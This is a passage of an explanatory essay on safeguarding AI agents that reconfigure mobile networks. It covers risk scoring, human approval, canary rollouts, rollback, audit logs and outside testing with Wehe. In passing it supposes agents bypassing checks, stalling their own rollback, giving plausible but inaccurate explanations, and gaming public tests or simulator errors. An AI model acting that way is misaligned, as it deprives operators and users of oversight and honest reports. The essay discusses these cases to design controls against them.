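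Protogeros and colleagues propose keeping the model and having AI agents maintain it. A coding agent extends the verifier, software compares the verifier's predictions with a trusted simulator or with emulated routers, and the agent corrects any disagreement. Adding a feature cost between $19 and $42. In one case the agents first followed the written standard, and the comparison showed that the reference software ranked routes in a different order. The researchers acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't prove the model is right, but hand-written models don't come with proofs either.

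### Three promises to users

An operator could use a verifier to protect its users as well as its network, provided someone can state the protection precisely. Two protections that a verifier could check are:

- **Emergency calls get through.** For every site, every emergency-call packet and every single link failure, the packet reaches an emergency centre.
- **The network blocks only what is on the published list.** For every packet from a user, if a filter drops the packet, its destination is on the list.

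Even these rules can be ambiguous or miss mistakes. Brown and colleagues observe that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four meanings. A rule that phones must reach emergency centres could mean that every phone must reach every centre, or that each need reach only one. Checking the blocking rule would confirm that the filters match the list, but it wouldn't have caught the mistake that put the Italian nunnery's site on the list.

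"No unfair slowing" is much harder to state. Suppose the operator tries "no user may get less than half the speed of another user in the same cell". In the earlier example, user A could receive 20 Mbit/s with all the airtime and user B could receive 2. The rule limits A to one sixth of the airtime, so A gets 3.3 Mbit/s and B gets 1.7. Under proportional fairness they would get 10 and 1. A might reasonably call the new rule unfair, and no verifier can settle whether it is.

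Speed is also technically hard to verify in advance, because it depends on who is using the network and how good their signals are, as well as on the settings. Protogeros and colleagues say that verification still largely cannot check performance properties. A verifier with a model of the routers' queues could check something narrower, such as whether two video companies' traffic always joins the same queue. That would catch an operator favouring its own films, but not a scheduler that gives B no airtime.

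### Trying the change on a digital twin

A digital twin can test some of what the verifier's model leaves out. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a use in 3GPP's specifications that is close to the hillside case. The operator uses the twin to simulate putting some cells to sleep and to estimate the effect on energy use, speed and delay.

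For cell 12, the digital twin uses recent measurements, which show no phones on the far side of the hill at night. It therefore predicts that nobody will lose service, and the proposal passes. The prediction doesn't account for someone who might need to call for help there on a later night, such as a walker who breaks a leg.

A twin can also be wrong about conditions it does represent. In tests with 4 to 16 cells, *OpenTwin* (2026) found median errors of 14.4 to 34.9 percent before calibration with live measurements and 2.7 to 6.5 percent afterwards. Half of the errors were larger than these medians. Suppose a twin predicts that a change will leave the slowest phone with 1.2 Mbit/s, and the operator's minimum is 1 Mbit/s. The phone will still get about 1.1 Mbit/s if the prediction is 6.5 percent too high, but only about 0.9, below the minimum, if it is 35 percent too high.

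It isn't enough for a digital twin to match today's measurements either, because the operator wants to know what will happen after a change. *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a controller in each of 100 twins of a real test network, then ran the controllers on the real equipment. Several twins that predicted traffic well still produced controllers that performed badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* offers a likely reason: small errors build up over a series of decisions, and a controller can learn to exploit them.

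Better data should help a digital twin catch bad changes. TM Forum describes a project at the operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison that applies data-quality rules to the twin its agents use. The operator reports repairing faults 20 percent faster, but that result covers the whole system and doesn't measure how many bad changes the twin stopped.

### Scoring the risk

Most changes don't need every possible check, so an operator needs a way to pick out the dangerous ones. In July, Sharma (2026) of the network equipment maker Ericsson proposed a scoring system for this in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*. The system intercepts each decision before it reaches the network and scores it on six dimensions. Cell 12 comes from Sharma's example, in which it is the only cell that provides emergency coverage in its area.

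| Dimension | Lowest to highest | Range | Weight | Switching off cell 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | One piece of equipment to the whole network | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action | Reading data to shutting down | 0–4 | 1 | 3 |
| Service affected | Simple connected devices to emergency services | 1–4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Agent's autonomy | Advisory to autonomous | 0–2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Immediate to irreversible | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
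| Recent pattern | Normal to oscillating or a sudden burst | 0–2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

1 + 3 + (1.5 × 4) + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13

The total determines what happens next.

| Level | Score | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Below 5 | Carry out the change and record it |
| Medium | 5 to below 9 | Check it against limits the operator has set, such as a range for transmission power |
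| High | 9 to below 13 | Ask one independent validator, which can be another model or a set of rules |
| Critical | 13 or more | Ask three validators; two must agree, or all three if the change affects emergency services |

In Sharma's example, one of three validators approves switching off a cell because it is carrying no traffic. The other two object because this would remove the area's emergency coverage, so the system blocks the change and notifies the operator.

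The total was 13, the lowest score that counts as critical. If the operator had labelled the agent "supervised" instead of "autonomous", the total would have been 12 and a single validator would have decided. If that validator had been the one that checked only traffic, the area would have lost its emergency coverage.

Effects on ordinary users also count for little in the scores. Suppose an autonomous agent slows customers on cheap plans in one cell. The change scores 1 for affecting one piece of equipment, 1 for altering settings, 3 after weighting for affecting ordinary broadband, and 2 for the agent's autonomy. If the agent can reverse the change at once, that adds nothing and the total is 7, so the system only checks the operator's limits. If the operator has set no minimum speed, the change passes, because Sharma's system treats a missing limit as a pass.

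The proposal is also unclear about what happens when no validator is available. One passage requires high-risk changes to go to the operator, while another has the system fall back on the simple limits check. Nobody has yet reported how well the system works. Sharma compares it with a list of known attacks and with the EU's AI Act but reports no trial. He recommends that operators first run it in a mode that only records its verdicts.

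Labarta and colleagues have tested a different way to judge risk, based on activity inside the language model. They ran ten models on a small emulated network, counted the broken parts before and after each command, and labeled a command harmful if the count rose. They trained detectors to predict harm from the models' internal activity just before each command ran. At the same rate of false alarms, these detectors missed 28 to 38 percent fewer harmful commands than a detector that used only the command, the visible state of the network and the model's confidence. This is promising, but "harm" here meant lost connections, so the detectors were not trained to catch commands that only made users' service slower.

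### Who makes the change?

None of these checks helps if the agent can bypass them. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the agent to proposing changes, while a separate system verifies, authorises and carries them out. The paper distinguishes between what a system can infer, what it can verify and what it has authority to do. A more capable model may infer more, but that doesn't by itself justify giving it more authority.

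*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (Ngo, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which the language model is never allowed to change settings itself. It can request logs and settings through a few restricted tools, for a limited number of rounds, and then recommend a change. Separate software applies the change only after a person approves it.

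One team tested this on real 5G equipment with a robot dog that sent live video as it walked between two cells. The team deliberately chose bad handover settings, so the robot's connection kept switching back and forth between the cells and the video stuttered. The model found the cause and recommended new settings, and the video became steadier after the operator approved them. The experiment compared one run with the system and one without it.

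Under Zhang and colleagues' principle, software could approve routine changes, whereas Ngo and colleagues require a person to approve every change. Requiring a person is safer for a new agent, but changes can then go live only as fast as people can review them. In both designs, the software that commits a change can be much simpler than the agent, and so easier to inspect. It should also recheck the state of the network just before acting, because the AWS outage began when a program relied on an out-of-date check.

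### Asking a person

After the system blocks its plan, the hillside agent proposes leaving cell 12 on but halving its capacity overnight. The new plan scores 10, and a validator confirms that emergency calls will still work. Under the operator's policy, the proposal then goes to an engineer.

Krentsel and colleagues report that Google makes "thousands of configuration changes per day" to its long-distance network. At 3,000 a day, that is about one every 29 seconds. If an engineer needs ten minutes to review each change properly, the operator needs 21 engineers reviewing at all times.

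Suppose the risk score sends only 4 percent of the changes to people, or five an hour. One engineer would need 50 minutes of each hour to review them, which is now a realistic workload. But 2,880 changes a day go live without a person seeing them, and the weights in the score determine which ones.

Reviewers may also stop looking closely. If 1 in 100 proposals is bad, an engineer who receives five an hour sees a bad one about every 20 hours. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 99 percent of the time, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are checking.

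There is little direct evidence on how engineers respond to agents' proposals. Bilal and colleagues hold that findings about people and automation from other fields still need to be tested in network and IT operations. Reviews probably prevent some errors, since the FCC found that a lack of peer or management review had contributed to recent outages. But three Nokia engineers reviewed the plan that led to Optus's emergency-call failure and missed the mistake.

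An approval can involve very little. In the robot-dog demonstration, the operator asked what values the model recommended, then typed "Approve". In the published dialogue, the model recommends raising the handover offset to 4 dB, but a separate screenshot of the system shows an offset of 6 after approval. This may not be an error, because the dialogue is simplified and the units may differ. Still, a reviewer should be able to confirm that the software applied exactly the values they approved.

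I would trust human approval more if operators tested it. They could occasionally give reviewers proposals with known faults and count how many the reviewers reject. They could also show reviewers the predicted effect on the worst-served users as well as the average. In the hillside case, the engineer sees that the change saves electricity, keeps emergency coverage and barely alters the district's average speed, so approving it seems reasonable.

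### Safe changes that combine badly

Each check described so far examines one proposal at a time, so it can miss conflicts between proposals. Suppose cells 20 and 21 cover the same valley. One agent proposes to switch off cell 20 because cell 21 covers the area, while another proposes to switch off cell 21 because cell 20 does. Either change would be safe alone, but together they would leave the valley without service. Sharma's system looks for conflicts only between proposals for the same equipment, so it would miss this one.

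The simplest remedy is to make one change at a time and check each proposal against the network as the previous change left it. This is slow, but checking every combination in advance is even slower, because 20 waiting proposals can combine in more than a million ways.

Making changes one at a time doesn't prevent harm that builds up slowly. If a rule lets each change slow a user by up to 5 percent, ten permitted changes can leave that user with about 60 percent of the original speed (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). The operator would need to compare each proposal with a fixed starting point as well as with yesterday's network.

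The order of steps also matters. Bilal and colleagues stress that a network can pass through an unsafe state on its way to a correct one. During an upgrade, Optus's engineers isolated a firewall before redirecting the calls that went through it. A verifier that checked only the intended final state could have approved that upgrade.

### Whose rules do the checks enforce?

The hillside change goes live with every check complete. Households that rely on cell 12 now have slower internet every night. Among the people affected is a nurse who works late shifts and makes video calls home at 1 a.m. The operator had no rule setting a minimum night-time speed. Such a rule could have prevented the slowdown, and the twin could have tested the change against it.

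The operator writes the verifier's properties, sets the twin's targets and chooses the weights in the risk score. Sharma's system lets only authorised staff change its rules, and it records each change. That should stop an agent from weakening its own limits, but the operator can still weaken them at any time.

Better checks can also make unfair treatment more reliable. If an operator set the verifier to check that every router puts the operator's own video service ahead of a rival's, the verifier would report an error on any router that treated the two equally.

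## What can monitoring and rollback repair?

Cell 12 now runs at half capacity every night. Suppose the agent proposes the same change at 2,000 more cells. Checks before release can't predict every effect, so the operator can start with a few cells, measure what happens and restore the old settings if service gets worse. This works only if the measurements reveal the harm and someone works out which change caused it.

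### Starting with a few cells

Engineers call the small part of a system that receives a change first a canary, after the birds that miners once carried to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, describes a procedure that would work roughly like this in a mobile network:

1. The operator picks 40 cells as the canary and a similar group of cells for comparison, which keep their old settings.
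2. The agent halves the night-time capacity of the canary cells.
3. Monitoring software compares the two groups on things that users would notice, such as dropped calls and delay.
4. If the canary is doing much worse, the software halts the rollout and restores the old settings, or calls an engineer.
5. If the groups are similar, the agent extends the change to more cells and the software compares again.

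The comparison group matters because service also varies for reasons unrelated to the change. Suppose dropped calls in the canary rise from 1.0 to 1.5 percent on the night of the change, while a storm raises them from 1.0 to 1.4 percent in the comparison group. The change probably caused only 0.1 percentage points of the canary's increase, but someone who looked only at the canary would attribute all 0.5 points to it.

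Cells are harder to isolate from each other than copies of a website. If a canary cell pushes phones onto a neighbour in the comparison group, both groups get worse and the harm looks smaller than it is. The comparison cells should therefore be similar to the canary cells but not next to them. Google also advises running only one canary at a time, which would require agents with separate jobs to test their changes one after another.

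The choice of canary cells also affects users. A quiet rural cell exposes fewer people to a bad change, but its few calls provide little evidence. If the operator always tests there, the same people bear the risk every time. *Reflection*, by Qureshi, Mahimkar and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin and AT&T, is about automating the choice of test locations for cellular upgrades.

Staged changes are already routine on some large networks. *A Composition Framework for Change Management* (Mahimkar, Andrade and colleagues, 2021) describes software that a large operator had used for three years to plan changes and verify their impact. *Backbone Change Management* (Subraveti, 2025) reports more than a million operations a year on a backbone network, with people involved in less than 0.5 percent of them. Software checks the equipment's health before and after each operation, and again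 once the equipment is back in service. The paper reports no major incidents, but slower service for a few people at night wouldn't normally count as one.

Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that, by Waze's own estimate, canaries can prevent a quarter of the navigation app's incidents. That figure may not carry over to radio networks, which are harder to divide into separate groups than an app.

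A canary can also pass when service is bad everywhere. Google's automated checker, which *canary analysis* (2018) describes, checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse", but not whether either group is healthy. If people at the edge of a cell already had unusable connections, a change that left them that way would pass. Google therefore recommends checking fixed targets as well.

### How long does harm take to show?

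Suppose 1.0 percent of calls normally drop, and a change raises this to 1.2 percent. Both figures vary by chance, so the operator needs enough calls to tell a real rise from bad luck. A common standard accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real rise of this size, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of calls needed in each group is roughly

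(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

where p is the old rate and q is the new one. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the power. With p = 0.010 and q = 0.012, the answer is about 43,000 calls.

If the canary and the comparison group each carry 43,000 calls an hour, the rise takes an hour to detect. Now suppose it affects only users who make 1 percent of the calls, such as people at the edges of cells. They make 430 calls an hour in each group, so even an operator that counts their calls separately needs 100 hours to detect it. An operator that watches only the total sees dropped calls rise from 1.0 to 1.002 percent and needs more than a year to be confident that the rise is real.

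| Harm | Calls the operator watches | Calls needed in each group | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's dropped calls rise from 1.0 to 1.2 percent | All | 43,000 | 1 hour |
| The same rise, but only for the 1 percent group | That group's | 43,000 | 100 hours |
| The same rise, but only for the 1 percent group | All | 390 million | More than a year |
| The 1 percent group's dropped calls rise from 1 to 10 percent | That group's | About 100 | About 15 minutes |
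| The 1 percent group's dropped calls rise from 1 to 10 percent | All | About 200,000 | Nearly 5 hours |

Operators therefore need to break their monitoring down by group. But an operator that tests 100 groups at the 5 percent level will get about five false alarms each time, even if nothing is wrong. A stricter threshold for each group can bring the chance of any false alarm back to about 5 percent, but it raises the number of calls needed from 43,000 to about 100,000, so harm to the small group would take about ten days to show. The formula assumes that calls drop independently. In practice one fault can drop many calls at once, so the real delays would be longer.

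Someone also has to choose the groups. An operator might separate users by plan, phone model, neighbourhood or distance from the mast and still miss a group nobody thought of.

Night-time changes are especially slow to assess. If the 40 canary cells together carry 500 calls an hour between midnight and 5 a.m., they need about 17 nights to reach 43,000 calls. The nurse who phones home at 1 a.m. could have frozen video for more than two weeks before the figures showed a small rise in dropped calls. The problem might never appear in those figures, because video can freeze without the call dropping.

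### Which change should the operator undo?

When service gets worse after several changes, the operator has to work out which one to reverse. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Nokia studied this problem for self-organizing networks. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa, in *An Adaptive Observation Window for Verifying Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks*, describe software that works in three steps:

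1. It groups each changed cell with its neighbours.
2. It compares each group's recent measurements with its normal behaviour.
3. It proposes restoring the old settings in cells whose group has got worse.

The software measures how far a figure has worsened in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the figure normally varies. In one example, a cell's handover success rate stays between 99.1 and 99.9 percent, then falls to 90.2 percent. The software scores the lower rate as −2.26, meaning 2.26 standard deviations below average.

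The groups often overlap. In another example, the network changes cells 1, 3 and 5, and service then worsens in cells 2 and 4. Cell 4 is a neighbour of all three changed cells, so any of the changes could be responsible. Undoing all three will probably restore service, but may also discard two good changes. Undoing them one at a time shows which one caused the problem, but three trials take five hours if each needs 100 minutes of measurements, as in the researchers' simulation. The software therefore starts with the most likely cause. *A constraint optimization-based resolution of verification collisions in self-organizing networks* (Tsvetkov, Carle and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to choose which undo requests to combine when there isn't time for separate trials.

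There can be many suspects. *A Steiner Tree-Based Verification Approach for Handling Topology Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* (Tsvetkov, Ali-Tolppa and colleagues) includes a plan for a real 4G network in November 2013 with 166 undo actions in its first step. Carrying out that many at once is itself a big change, and it makes it hard to tell which of them helped.

Some of the changes flagged as possible causes of a problem will be harmless. When an energy-saving function switches a cell off, its neighbours start behaving unusually, and the software may attribute this to other recent changes nearby. In a simulation of part of Helsinki, the existing method undid harmless antenna adjustments. Service stayed closer to normal when Tsvetkov and colleagues handled the switchable cells separately. They also point out that a crowd arriving at a stadium can make a cell look faulty even though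 there is no setting to restore.

Undoing changes too quickly causes a different problem, because some improvements make service worse before they make it better. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa therefore used a running score for each cell:

new score = α × latest reading + (1 − α) × previous score

The patient method gave a reading a weight, α, of 0.2 when it was close to normal and 0.8 when it was more than two standard deviations away, so small dips had little effect while large ones counted almost fully. This method gave the best service in simulation. Two less patient methods kept interrupting the repair of badly configured cells, and service never returned to normal in the 20 hours simulated.

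However, its score can hide harm because each reading averages three measurements. The software can undo a change only when the average score for the group of cells falls below −1.75. If handover success fell to four standard deviations below normal in every cell while the other two measurements stayed normal, the average would be about −1.3, and the software would leave the change in place however long the problem lasted.

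Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa also suggest that future verification software should query the control functions before undoing their changes. A function that needed more time to reach its target could reject the rollback, but would have to estimate how long it needed. This is reasonable for a simple control loop halfway through an adjustment, but an LLM agent that had made a harmful change could use it to delay the reversal. An operator could let the agent explain why a change needs more time, but leave the decision to the monitoring system.

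### Changes that expire

A bad change can also cut off the connection that engineers need to reverse it. NETCONF, an internet standard for configuring network equipment, has an optional safeguard called a confirmed commit. Enns (2011), in *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)*, specifies how it works:

1. The agent prepares a new configuration on the router without putting it into effect.
2. It commits the configuration provisionally, and the router starts a timer, which is 10 minutes by default.
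3. The agent or a separate monitor checks that the network still works.
4. If it does, the agent or monitor sends a second commit to make the change permanent.
5. If no confirmation arrives in time, the router restores its old configuration.

The router normally restores the old configuration early if it restarts or loses the session that made the change. The equipment maker Juniper says in *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* that this restores access after a change locks people out. An automatic restore might have shortened the Rogers outage, because the router could have put the deleted filter back without an engineer having to reach it. But the central routers had already crashed and might still have needed repair.

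If the agent checks only that the router responds before confirming a change, the change will stay in place even if it causes harm that takes an hour to show. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) includes a proposed clarification that a successful confirming commit "cannot be reverted", so undoing the change later requires another method. The standard lets a different session confirm the change if it has the right token, so an operator could give the token to an independent monitor and withhold it from the agent.

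A longer timer allows more time for checks, but it also gives other agents more time to make changes that a rollback could erase, because the router restores its whole earlier configuration. Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration to prevent this. A ten-minute lock is a small inconvenience, but a lock lasting the 100 hours needed to detect harm to a small group would block urgent repairs. Confirmed commits are therefore best suited to sudden failures.

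### Limiting the pace of change

An operator can also limit how quickly an agent makes changes. If the agent may change 20 cells an hour and harm takes two hours to show, the change will have reached 40 cells when monitoring halts it. If the harm takes 100 hours to show, the change will have reached all 2,000 cells in the network. The operator has to set the pace by the slowest harm it wants to catch, so a change with subtle effects on a small group may take weeks to roll out.

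Limiting the number of users affected makes more sense than limiting the number of commands, since a single action disconnected every device on AT&T's network. The operator also needs a separate, higher limit for rollback, because restoring 2,000 cells at 20 an hour would take more than four days. This limit should apply only to returning equipment to a saved configuration, so that the agent can't use it for new changes.

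### Keeping the last settings

If the agent or the control plane stops working, the equipment can "fail static", meaning it keeps its last settings, as Google's network briefly did in its 2019 outage. Google Cloud promised afterwards to make the network run longer this way. It also promised to save the control plane's configuration at each location, which it expected to make recovery about ten times faster.

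The same outage showed that this approach can fail to protect anything new. In one Google service that handles requests to customers' applications, existing applications kept using their old configuration, but requests to applications created during the outage returned errors. A mobile network that failed static might similarly keep existing calls going but be unable to connect new phones.

Old settings can also become harmful. If the control system fails at 4 a.m. while cell 12 is at half capacity, the cell will still be at half capacity during the morning rush. A temporary setting should therefore have an expiry time stored in the equipment itself, so that cell 12 returns to full capacity at 5 a.m. unless it receives a valid instruction to do otherwise.

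### Agents that undo their own changes

Some LLM agents can already reverse their own work. In their 2026 tests of configuration repair, Asadli and colleagues gave agents a tool that removed every edit made since the last successful verification. They instructed the agents to make small edits and to "consider rolling back" if verification found new faults. Small edits help because a rollback also removes any good edits made since the last successful verification.

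The agents in these tests worked on configurations that carried no users' traffic, so they could try a bad edit and withdraw it harmlessly. On a live network, each failed attempt could interrupt someone's service. The agents also decided when to use the tool, and an agent that has misjudged a change may misjudge its effects too. Bilal and colleagues instead treat canary and rollback rules as controls that an agent must not be able to bypass. The agent can still help by suggesting which recent change may be at fault.

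Operators can monitor the agent as well as the network. They can track which commands it tries, how often other systems refuse them and whether its explanations match its actions. If the agent seems to be exceeding its instructions, staff can suspend its permissions while the equipment keeps running.

### When does rollback repair the harm?

To roll back a change, an operator needs a saved copy of the old settings and a way to reach the equipment. The old settings also have to suit the current network. If another agent has closed a neighbouring cell since the change, restoring them could leave a gap in coverage.

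Restoring a faulty part can overload other systems with a surge of requests, as happened at AT&T and AWS. An operator can reduce this risk by reconnecting users gradually, as Rogers did, though the last users to be reconnected will wait longer.

Even a perfect rollback can't undo every harm. Suppose a change stops all emergency calls in a canary that carries 43,000 calls an hour. If the mix of calls resembles that in AT&T's outage, about 12 calls an hour would be emergency calls. A monitor that tracked emergency calls separately could raise an alarm after three failures in a row, or about 15 minutes. That would be far quicker than the 13 hours at Optus, but three people would already have called for help without getting through. Automated test calls could find such a fault without waiting for a real emergency.

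Slower harms are also partly permanent. If the operator discovers after six weeks that cell 12's lower capacity has been disrupting the nurse's calls, it can refund part of her bill and restore the capacity that night, but she will still have missed some conversations.

If an operator told its agent to slow customers on cheap plans, the slowing is intended, so the operator has no fault to correct by rolling back. The canary test would pass if its targets allowed the slowing, and restoring the saved configuration might leave the same rule in place. Someone outside the company would have to order a change, and would need evidence of how the agent had treated those customers' traffic.

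## What can an audit prove, and to whom?

Evidence of how an agent treats users can come from inside the operator, where an auditor reads the records that the operator and its agents keep, or from outside, where researchers, regulators or users measure the service themselves. Records can show why a particular call froze, but the operator normally decides who reads them. Anyone can measure a call, but the measurement alone rarely shows why it was slow.

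### What a useful record holds

If the nurse complains that 1 a.m. calls keep freezing, then to find out why, an auditor would need six entries in the record of the change to cell 12.

| Entry | For cell 12 | What an auditor couldn't tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The energy agent, with the version of its model and instructions | Which agent made the change |
| Goal and weights | Save electricity and keep emergency coverage, with no minimum night-time speed | Whether the harm was a fault or followed from the goal |
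| Data seen | Night-time traffic for each cell | Whether the agent could have known who would lose out |
| Action | Halve capacity from midnight to 5 a.m. | What changed, and when |
| Authority | An engineer's approval, and the policy that required it | Who was responsible |
| Outcome | Electricity saved, and speeds and frozen calls for each group of users | Whether anyone's service got worse |

The entry recording the agent's goal matters most to the nurse. The agent did what its goal required, and the goal didn't mention her. Without that entry, an auditor could establish that the agent had permission to halve the capacity, but might not investigate further.

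Sharma proposes a log for risk-scored changes that records the agent's identity, the proposed action, the risk scores, the validators' answers, any conflict with another agent, and the final verdict with its rationale. That is enough to reconstruct how the checks handled a change. But the log omits the agent's goal and the service that users received afterwards, so an auditor couldn't use it to explain the frozen calls.

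An agent can keep its name while its model, instructions and permissions change. NGMN wants each agent to have a provable identity that lasts throughout its life, so that its history stays attached to it. Its permissions should expire when a task ends. Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas told Fierce Network that operators running several agents without identities risk having untraceable agents that nobody approved. NGMN doesn't know how far operators already use such identities.

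NGMN would use a trust score to decide when to widen an agent's limits. It suggests measuring decision accuracy, the success rate of changes and the false positive rate. An agent that reliably slowed the customers it was meant to slow could score well on all three.

Records also have to be kept long enough to trace old errors. On 8 March 2017, nearly all AT&T customers who made calls over its 4G network lost access to 911 for five hours, and about 12,600 people tried to call but couldn't get through in the normal way. The FCC's *March 8th, 2017 AT&T VoLTE 911 Outage Report and Recommendations* (2017) traces the outage to a wrong version of a list of addresses that the emergency system trusted. AT&T had put that version into its inventory system, where it did no harm until an unrelated change copied it onto the live network. The company kept the inventory system's logs for 90 days and couldn't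 determine when or why the wrong version had been entered. An AI agent that prepares settings for rare events, such as floods, could leave errors that stay dormant for much longer.

An operator could keep a record of every change to a goal, weight or policy, plus a random sample of the fast decisions that follow. Keeping all of those decisions isn't practical. At 200 bytes each, a scheduler's decisions in one cell could fill about 17 gigabytes a day, and a large network has tens of thousands of cells.

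### Making agents verifiable

Much of the current work on such records comes from the industry. *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reports that TM Forum has urged operators to limit their agents' authority and verify what the agents do. Pearce asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they can't prove what it did, why, or whether it stayed within its limits.

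A project at TM Forum called Zero-trust agents for Autonomous Networks tries to make this proof possible. "Zero trust" means that the system checks an agent each time, even if the agent is already inside the network. The project has four parts:

- **Identity.** Only approved agents can operate.
- **Policy.** Software checks every action against the agent's limits.
- **Observability.** The operator can follow what happens across a whole chain of agents and tools.
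- **Evidence.** Critical actions leave a record for later audit.

The team demonstrated this at an industry event in 2026. The project's account describes what the system is meant to do for operators but reports no results from a live network.

TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust this is the layer that fixes it* describes another project, Agent Fabric, for agents from different vendors. The agents follow procedures that the operator approved in advance. A log that nobody can alter records each exchange between different vendors' agents and names the agent that acted, and the operator can replay the exchange later. The project aims for proof that "an operator and a regulator can stand behind", but its description includes no way for a regulator or a user to obtain the log.

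A common way to protect a log is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry and include it in the next. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An operator that held the only copy could still recompute the whole chain, so it would need to send the latest code to an outsider, such as a regulator, every day. The operator then couldn't rewrite last month's records unnoticed, and the records would stay private because the code reveals practically nothing about their contents.

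A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. An agent might change a setting through an old management tool that doesn't write to the log. To find such gaps, an auditor can compare the log with the settings on the equipment and look for changes that have no entry.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An LLM agent can write a reason for each action. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which slowed file backups in one district, says it did so "to protect video calls during congestion". Its record shows that the district's busiest cell was 40 percent full and the agent's instructions included "keep profitable customers". The explanation is plausible, but the recorded facts don't support it.

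A language model's explanation of an action is generated text, and nothing forces it to match what determined the action. If an operator trains its agent on explanations that reviewers accept, the agent's explanations may become more acceptable without becoming more accurate. Other software can record the goal, the data and the action, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent for them. The explanation still gives the auditor something to check.

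The auditor can also run an experiment on old decisions:

1. Take 1,000 recorded decisions about customers on cheap plans.
2. Change the plan in each record to an expensive one, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the same version of the agent on both sets, in a copy that isn't connected to the network.
4. Compare how often it slows the customer.

If the agent slows 12 percent of customers when given their original records and 3 percent when the plan in those records is altered, the plan affects its decisions, regardless of how it explains them. The auditor would have to repeat each case, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The experiment could understate the effect if the agent guesses a customer's plan from something else, such as an old phone.

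A record of an agent's goals also may not show how much weight the agent gives each one. Unlike a trained controller's score, an instruction such as "keep profitable customers" has no exact weights, so an auditor can estimate how much it counts only by studying many of the agent's actions.

### How Wehe tests a network from outside

Wehe is a phone app that tests whether a network treats one application's traffic differently. A team led by researchers at Northeastern University developed it, and people have run more than two million tests since 2017, according to the Internet Society. Li, Niaki and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, explain how it works:

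1. The researchers record the traffic of an application, such as YouTube playing a video.
2. The user's phone exchanges the recorded traffic with one of Wehe's servers. Network equipment that inspects the contents takes it for YouTube.
3. The phone also exchanges a copy in which every 0 has become a 1 and every 1 a 0. The packets have the same sizes and timing, but the equipment can't recognise the contents.
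4. Wehe compares at least 100 speed readings from each version. It reports unequal treatment only if a statistical test finds a difference, the average speeds differ by at least 10 percent, and a second pair of runs agrees.

The altered copy is a control. *Challenges in Net Neutrality Violation Detection* (2021) explains that the copy should not receive any special treatment that depends on recognising the application. The researchers flip the bits rather than use random data because they had found that random data could itself trigger different treatment.

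One person's test can still mislead, for example if the signal fades halfway through. Li and colleagues therefore combined 1,045,413 tests that 126,249 people ran between January 2018 and January 2019. They had enough tests to judge 144 internet providers and found that 30, across seven countries, limited at least one application to a fixed speed or blocked it. The most common limit was 1.5 Mbit/s, and nearly all the cases involved video. More than 60 percent of the tests came from the United States, so the study probably missed cases elsewhere.

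The researchers also tested the argument that operators slow video to relieve congestion. They had daytime and night-time tests for 71 combinations of provider and application that showed slowing. In 60 of these, the time of day made no difference, and four had too few tests to judge. In the other seven, slowing was less common at busy times, probably because a crowded network was often slower than the limit anyway. As at Comcast a decade earlier, the limits did not appear to depend on congestion.

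Outside tests can also contradict an operator's denial. Sprint, an American mobile operator, told the researchers that it did not single out "Skype or any individual content provider in this way". By 2019 the researchers' tests no longer showed Sprint slowing Skype, but did show it singling out some video services. In January 2018, only 4.8 percent of YouTube tests on Sprint had been affected, perhaps because the limit applied only to uncommon plans.

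Regulators now use Wehe as well. The French regulator Arcep's annual report, *L'état de l'internet en France* (2026), lists it among the tools that Arcep wants to connect to its complaints site. Arcep received more than 70,000 complaints in 2025, and 97 of them concerned net neutrality, down from 618 in 2018. The number may have fallen because operators broke the rules less often, but people can complain only about treatment they notice.

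### What Wehe misses

Wehe compares the speeds of two versions of a recording of traffic on one phone. In the earlier example, user B at the edge of the cell got 1 Mbit/s under proportional fairness. Both versions would run at that speed on B's phone, so Wehe would show no difference. It would also miss an agent that slowed all traffic for customers on cheap plans or in one neighbourhood.

Li and colleagues couldn't separate their results by price plan, because phones give apps no standard way to find out which plan a customer has. They found that Verizon limited some YouTube tests to 2 Mbit/s and others to 4 Mbit/s, and suspected two different plans were responsible.

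Wehe would also miss treatment that depends on a video company's internet addresses, because its tests run to its own servers. It might also miss treatment based on the size and timing of packets, which are the same in both versions. Li and colleagues expect operators to rely more on size and timing as encryption hides packet contents, and suggest adding another control recording that doesn't resemble any application.

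An operator could also cheat by recognising the addresses of Wehe's servers and treating test traffic better than real traffic. A learning agent might discover this tactic without instructions if its score included public test results. Li and colleagues report no such case. Testers could make such cheating harder by changing servers often and using real applications.

Wehe also doesn't identify which network caused a slow result. Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues point out that traffic may cross several networks between the phone and the server.

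### Testing two customers side by side

To detect different treatment of customers, researchers would need to compare people rather than applications. A matched-pair test could work like this:

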